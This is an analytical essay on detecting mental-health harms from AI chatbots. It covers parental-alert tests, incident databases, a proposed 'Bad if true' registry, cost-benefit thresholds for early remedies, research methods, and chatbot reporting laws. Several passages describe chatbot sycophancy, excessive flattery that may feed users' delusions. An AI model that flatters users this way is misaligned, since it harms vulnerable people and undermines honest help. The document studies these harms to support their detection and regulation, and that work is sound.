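Outsiders can test parts of OpenAI's detection system. In Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts and explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. The parents' accounts received no alerts. OpenAI told Reuters, in a report carried by Geo News, that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours and that much of the testing might have ended before then. Common Sense Media, the non-profit behind the institute, replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert.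 Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

A dozen accounts are too few to estimate the system's sensitivity, and the company may set a higher threshold for alerting a parent than for counting a user in its statistics. But the test gives reason to doubt that the number of alerts reflects the number of teenagers in danger. In August the Youth AI Safety Institute had already noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew how often the alerts failed or how long they took to reach parents.

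People also have to review what the software flags. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. If a company has 580 flags and time to review only 50, lowering the flagging threshold to catch more real cases will mostly lengthen the queue.

### Incident databases

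Two public databases of AI incidents, which might seem to be the nearest thing to a Yellow Card scheme, rely largely on published reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, builds its database from news articles. The AI Incident Database, an independent project, also accepts submissions from anyone.

A database built from the news cannot give an earlier warning than the news does. It also reflects what reporters choose to cover, so it will contain more dramatic deaths than cases of slowly growing dependence, and more cases from countries whose newspapers cover AI closely. The Danish student who became manic after uploading his diary would not have appeared in it until he contacted a journalist, about six months after leaving hospital.

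Counting the entries is even less reliable than counting reports about a drug. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* is a single entry about the Danish hospital study, which identified 38 patients who might have come to harm, while another entry might concern one person. A researcher could still calculate something like a reporting ratio, such as the share of each chatbot's incidents that involve delusions, but the result would partly depend on which stories reporters associate with which product.

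The entry on the Danish study also has a label that goes further than the evidence. It classes the study as an incident, meaning that harm has occurred, on the grounds that chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". An AI system wrote that explanation, and the OECD notes that the information does not represent its official views. The Danish psychiatrists described the consequences only as potentially harmful, and their search of patients' notes could not establish cause.

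The databases are more useful as an index. A psychiatrist who sees an unusual patient can look for similar stories, and a researcher can find cases to follow up. J. Nathan Matias and Amy Orben have proposed a registry for this purpose, called a "Bad if true" list. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation that supports the idea, says the registry would record early evidence of severe harms without confirming them. Each suspected harm would move up, down or off the list as researchers learned more. The OECD's entry on the Danish study, by contrast, already describes the harm as established.

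## What early detection of AI harms would require

The "Bad if true" list is part of a larger plan that Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias published in *Science* in 2025. They argue that research on digital technology is stuck in a "failing cycle". Companies release products to millions of people and leave much of the safety research to universities and charities, which have little money and poor access to data. Good causal evidence then arrives late or not at all. Without it, governments struggle to regulate, and companies that expect no regulation have little reason to pay for safety research. According to the University of Cambridge, where Orben works, they also say that some executives have allegedly refused to put substantial money into safety research without causal evidence, and have also declined to fund the work needed to produce that evidence.

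In Nature's *The fight to keep big tech in check*, Orben writes that funders pay for research on a technology only once public concern about it is high. By then the product may be widely used. Two years after TikTok launched in Britain, it had 17.7 million monthly users there, 26% of the population.

### Testing a remedy before proving the harm

Researchers usually try to prove a harm before testing remedies. Orben and Matias propose doing both at once, with tests of remedies starting when there is "minimum viable evidence", the least evidence that would justify them. Panels would set that threshold, and could consist of people affected by the product, other members of the public, or experts making a rapid assessment. The panel would require less evidence if a company obstructed independent research and kept its own safety testing secret. Companies can currently make harm harder to prove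 by withholding data, and this rule would remove that advantage.

Testing a remedy can also help identify the cause of a harm. If a company gave a random half of its users a less flattering version of its chatbot, and those users had fewer delusional conversations than the other half, researchers would learn that the change worked and that flattery had probably contributed to those conversations.

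The proposal requires less evidence before remedies are tested, but it does not treat weak evidence as strong. In January 2025 Orben told worried parents that researchers could not show that social media was the main cause of the decline in young people's mental health.

Orben and Matias leave the thresholds to the panels. A reasonable scale might look like this:

| Action | Evidence that would be enough |
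|---|---|
| Add the suspected harm to a public registry | One detailed account of a severe case |
| Advise doctors to ask about the product | A few case reports |
| Test a small product change on some users | Several independent cases and a plausible mechanism |
| Require the change for everyone | A test showing that it works and does little damage |
| Ban the product or exclude an age group | Good evidence that the harm is common or severe, and that milder measures fail |
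| Create a new diagnosis | Criteria that different clinicians apply in the same way, and data showing a distinct condition |

### The cost of a false alarm and the cost of waiting

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and case reports suggest that it causes a severe psychotic episode in one user in 100,000 each year. If that is true, the chatbot harms 1,000 people a year. A study that could settle the question will take two years.

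In the meantime, the company could have the chatbot suggest a break and stop praising the user's ideas after two hours of continuous conversation. Suppose this would prevent a fifth of the episodes, or 400 over two years. If each episode costs $100,000 in treatment, lost earnings and suffering, the change would save $40 million. It would cost $2 million in engineering and inconvenience to users.

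The company could instead end every conversation after two hours. That might prevent four-fifths of the episodes and save $160 million, but many people value long conversations, so suppose the limit would cost $120 million.

Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is true, *B* the saving if it is true and *C* the cost of the measure. Acting is worthwhile on average if *pB* is greater than *C*, so *p* has to be greater than *C*/*B*. This threshold is 2/40, or 5%, for the small change and 120/160, or 75%, for the two-hour limit.

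The required probability falls further if the company can reverse its decision. Suppose that, if the alarm was false, the company would learn this within six months and withdraw the small change after paying only a quarter of its cost. The change would then lose $0.5 million if the alarm was false and gain $38 million if it was true. The company would break even at a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 38), or about 1.3%.

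| | Small change | Two-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| Saving if the alarm is true | $40 million | $160 million |
| Cost over two years | $2 million | $120 million |
| Probability needed if the measure has to stay for two years | 5% | 75% |
| Probability needed if the company can withdraw it after six months | 1.3% | 43% |

If the probability is 20%, waiting two years instead of making the small change saves $2 million but causes an average of $8 million in avoidable harm. A handful of good case reports could justify a probability of 20% but hardly one of 75%, so they support the small change but not the two-hour limit.

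*Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* (Uygun Tunç and Tunç, 2025) examines the argument from inductive risk, that scientists should consider the social consequences of being wrong when they decide how much evidence is enough. Critics worry that this mixes scientists' values with their findings. Giving the decision to a panel partly avoids the problem, because researchers can report a probability and let the panel decide what to do.

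The example depends heavily on how well the small change works. If it prevented only 1% of the episodes, it would save at most $2 million, and the company would have to be certain of the harm before acting.

Six months is also an optimistic estimate of how long it would take to learn whether the small change prevents psychotic episodes. If half the users received it, it would prevent about 50 episodes in that time. But at a typical rate of 25 first psychotic episodes per 100,000 people a year, each half would have about 6,250 from all causes, and chance alone would typically make the two totals differ by about 110. The company could find out much sooner whether the change made the chatbot endorse fewer delusions, but this would not show that fewer people became ill.

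### Avoiding the mistakes of social media research

Orben and Matias worry most about waiting too long, while Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*, worry more about governments acting on poor research. The second team includes Andrew Przybylski, Orben's co-author on the large reanalysis of teenagers' technology use. The team examined 25 of the most widely discussed recent reviews on technology and young people's mental health. Of the 12 systematic reviews, 11 assessed the quality of the studies they covered, but only four took quality into account in their main findings.

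They want AI researchers to avoid treating a technology as a single force that affects everyone in the same way. A teenager might use AI to check homework, talk to an invented boyfriend or look up symptoms of depression, and there is no reason to expect these uses to have the same effect. They are therefore alarmed by the prospect of surveys that ask how many hours a day people use AI. They recommend first asking children how they use AI, then studying records of actual use, and eventually running randomised trials of remedies such as content filters.

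They also advise researchers to draw a diagram of the suspected causes before they analyse any data. The diagram would show, for example, whether a poor relationship with parents leads to heavy chatbot use or results from it. Researchers studying social media often left this unclear, so they could not agree on which factors to adjust for.

Mansfield and colleagues cite a British survey in which four in five teenagers were using generative AI by 2023. Teenagers who never use it are becoming unusual and may differ from the rest in many other ways, so they make a poor comparison group. Researchers would do better to compare different kinds of use, or users of different versions of a chatbot. Most existing data also come from rich countries, although young people everywhere use these products.

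Mansfield and colleagues oppose blanket limits on age or time. They cite research suggesting that China's limit of three hours of gaming a week for minors did not reduce heavy play. Orben and Matias's approach is compatible with this view if governments treat new rules as tests. A government could introduce a time limit in some regions first, measure the results and drop the limit if it failed.

### Five practical measures

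| Measure | Delay it would shorten | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Routine questions about chatbot use | From the first patients to the first case reports | Clinics, professional bodies and medical schools |
| A code for chatbot involvement | From case reports to routine counts | Coding authorities, and doctors, who would have to use it |
| Repeated record searches at many hospitals | From a first estimate to a reliable trend | Hospitals, ethics boards and funders |
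| Donated chat logs | The dispute over cause | Users, researchers and companies |
| Regular company figures | From the company's knowledge to the public's | Companies, or lawmakers if companies refuse |

Asking patients about their AI use is the cheapest of these measures, and several teams of psychiatrists already recommend it. One such recommendation appears in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the Vanderbilt study. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) offers an interview guide that covers how and why patients use AI, how attached they are to it, whether it affects their beliefs or safety, and how it affects their daily life. The guide would distinguish someone who uses ChatGPT to summarise lecture notes from someone who seeks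 reassurance from a chatbot for hours every day. Hudon and colleagues based it on their reading of the literature and have not yet validated it. *The Parallel Consultation* found no validated screening questions on the subject.

Early detection needs at least one short question about chatbot use for every patient. Hudon and colleagues want doctors to decide how much to ask each patient, which makes sense in a busy clinic, but if doctors ask only when they already suspect a chatbot is involved, nobody will know how many other patients use one. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, a survey of young Americans, has suitable wording. It asks whether people have ever sought advice from a chatbot when feeling "sad, angry, nervous, or stressed", how often they do so and whether they have told anyone.

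Doctors also need a standard way to record the answer. The United States still uses its own version of ICD-10, and a federal committee considers additions to it at regular meetings. CDC's *ICD-10 Coordination and Maintenance Committee Meeting* (2026) lists proposals from that March for codes covering exposure to titanium dioxide and the toxic effects of hexane, a solvent. AHIMA, an association of health information professionals, commented on codes that the committee discussed in September 2025 for possible use from October 2026. At that speed, a code for chatbot involvement could take about a year, much less time than a new diagnosis. Doctors could add it to an existing diagnosis, such as a manic episode, without deciding whether the chatbot was the cause. The code would be of little use if doctors did not ask the question, and many might not bother to enter it.

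Record searches can find patients whose condition doctors have not given a diagnostic code. A search of 578,058 records at Vanderbilt found 187 relevant encounters involving 73 patients. The 28 cases of AI psychosis were too few to show whether a new model had made things worse. Twenty hospitals of the same size would find about 14 cases a month, which would make a doubling fairly easy to detect.

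Early detection would require the same search words and definitions, and even then the results would depend on judgement. The Vanderbilt raters agreed in 86.1% of cases when they sorted patients into groups, and in 83.3% when they decided what role the chatbot had played. In the published paper, one of the 28 patients fits none of the four roles, though *N + 1* had counted that patient as the only "co-author" case.

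Chat logs could help establish cause, which hospital notes rarely do. Psychiatrists in San Francisco plan to study such logs with researchers at Stanford, according to López González. They will compare patients' logs with their medical histories and treatment records, and look for patterns that identify a crisis.

Researchers can sometimes obtain logs without a company's permission. Mansfield and colleagues point out that privacy laws in Britain, California and Japan give people a right to a copy of their own data, which they can then donate. Companies could make these copies more useful by labelling each reply with the version of the model that produced it. Studies would also need logs from people who stayed well, but few of these people have an obvious reason to volunteer.

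Donation also lets researchers get data without relying on a company they may then hesitate to criticise. Przybylski and Matti Vuorre, another co-author of the paper, disclosed that they were contributing to a project between Meta and the Center for Open Science, a non-profit. They said their contributions did not need Meta's approval.

Only AI companies can count signs of distress among all their users. For these counts to be useful, companies should publish them on a fixed schedule, separately for each model, with the detection system's error rates. Without those details, even experts can misread them. For example, Bergson and colleagues write that their prevalence of 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07%, but theirs is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's is a share of ordinary users in one week. Because the figures measure different things, their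 similarity is not evidence that either is accurate.

### What companies had to report in late 2026

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, is the best-known reporting law for chatbots. The text of the law, California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, but not those used only for purposes such as customer service. Companies must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, but they don't have to send annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention until July 2027.

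The reports will describe the company's procedures and give one statistic, the number of times the chatbot referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. That statistic will be hard to interpret because a company that made its chatbot quicker to show a helpline number would report more referrals even if no more users were in danger.

An earlier draft of the law would have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject, and to undergo regular independent audits, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The count of times the chatbot raised the subject would have been especially valuable because it measures the product's behaviour. The final law limits the reports to the information it lists.

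Other states have followed, and MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve with such laws by mid-2026. All twelve require a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Connecticut and Rhode Island also cover threats to other people, and Georgia and Washington cover self-harm related to eating disorders. The required procedures do not cover delusions, the most common problem in the Danish hospital notes. The laws in Oregon and Washington take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Companies there will have to publish their annual reports on their own websites, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026).

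California added a second law, SB 1119, in September 2026 and named it after Adam Raine. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law limits the time minors can spend with chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported it. According to the California State Senate, the bill makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of output, including excessive flattery. Lawmakers acted on this kind of flattery, known as sycophancy, before researchers had shown that it makes anyone ill.

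SB 1119 also requires a yearly assessment of risks to children and an independent audit, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119*. The audits will be confidential, but the state's attorney general will publish an annual report on them from 2028. According to an analysis written for the California Legislature while the bill was under discussion, the attorney general would also collect complaints from the public and give qualified researchers access to anonymised, aggregated audit data. If both provisions are in the final law, California will have something close to the registry that Orben and Matias want, though only for harms to children.

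Laws on incidents involving the most advanced AI models mostly concern other dangers. Under California's SB 53, developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*. The state will publish anonymised summaries from 2027. But the law defines these incidents as events such as a catastrophe, a loss of control over a model, or theft of a model that leads to death or injury. A user becoming deluded after months of conversation would not normally qualify.

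The European Union's AI Act is broader. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to a person's health, to the EU's AI Office. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers specifies that harm to health can include harm to mental health. A company still has to learn of the harm and connect it to its model, which is the hardest step when the harm is a delusion. In December 2025 China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like chatbots that would require companies to watch for extreme emotions and dependence, and to have a person take over if a user threatens suicide. That might help the user, but it would not give researchers data on how common such crises are.

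### Objections to early naming and monitoring

Critics of the gaming disorder diagnosis feared that doctors would treat healthy players, and a hasty diagnosis for AI harms could have the same effect. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a review for psychiatrists, suggests asking patients, "What are your greatest concerns regarding an AI-driven future?" A translator who expects to lose her job could answer at length without having any disorder.

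Doctors can reduce this risk by recording chatbot use separately from illness. Hudon and colleagues say their guide is not a diagnostic or screening tool and that doctors should not assume AI use is harmful. They cite a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, in which a small group said the chatbot had interrupted suicidal thoughts. Telling every patient to stop using chatbots could therefore take away something that helps some of them. The psychiatrists in San Francisco prefer the term "AI-associated psychosis" because it leaves the cause open. But patients and journalists may not notice the distinction, and even a cautious name can make a condition sound more established than it is.

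Publicity can also prompt reports. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found 71 news articles that described only 36 different cases, so a registry that counted articles would have roughly doubled the number of people. Registry staff can merge duplicates if reports include enough detail, and they should record when each episode began as well as when it was reported. If a sudden batch of reports describes episodes from several years ago, publicity is probably the reason. A group of episodes that all began just after an update would deserve urgent attention.

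Matias defends collecting such reports, telling the University of Cambridge that "we gain nothing when people are told to mistrust their lived experience" and nobody is compiling the evidence. This is a good argument for listening to people, but they can still be wrong about what made them ill, so a registry needs a way to remove entries, as the "Bad if true" list would have. Consumer Reports thinks pooling evidence would also discourage people from drawing conclusions from a single study.

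Privacy is the hardest objection to answer. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and some will stop if they think a company, a researcher or a parent is reading. They would lose whatever comfort the conversations gave them, and the warning signs would disappear from the data. Proposed chatbot laws also conflict. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes a Maryland bill that restricts the data companies may collect, while other proposals would require them to check users' ages and report certain high-risk conversations.

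Some of the measures avoid most of this conflict. Donors choose to share their logs, although the logs may contain secrets about friends and relatives who did not agree. SB 243 bans personal information from companies' reports, and a company can publish totals without identifying anyone. Alerts to parents cannot avoid the conflict, because they have to reveal that a particular child has said something alarming. An alert may be worth the loss of privacy when a child is in immediate danger, but a false alert exposes a child who was never at risk.
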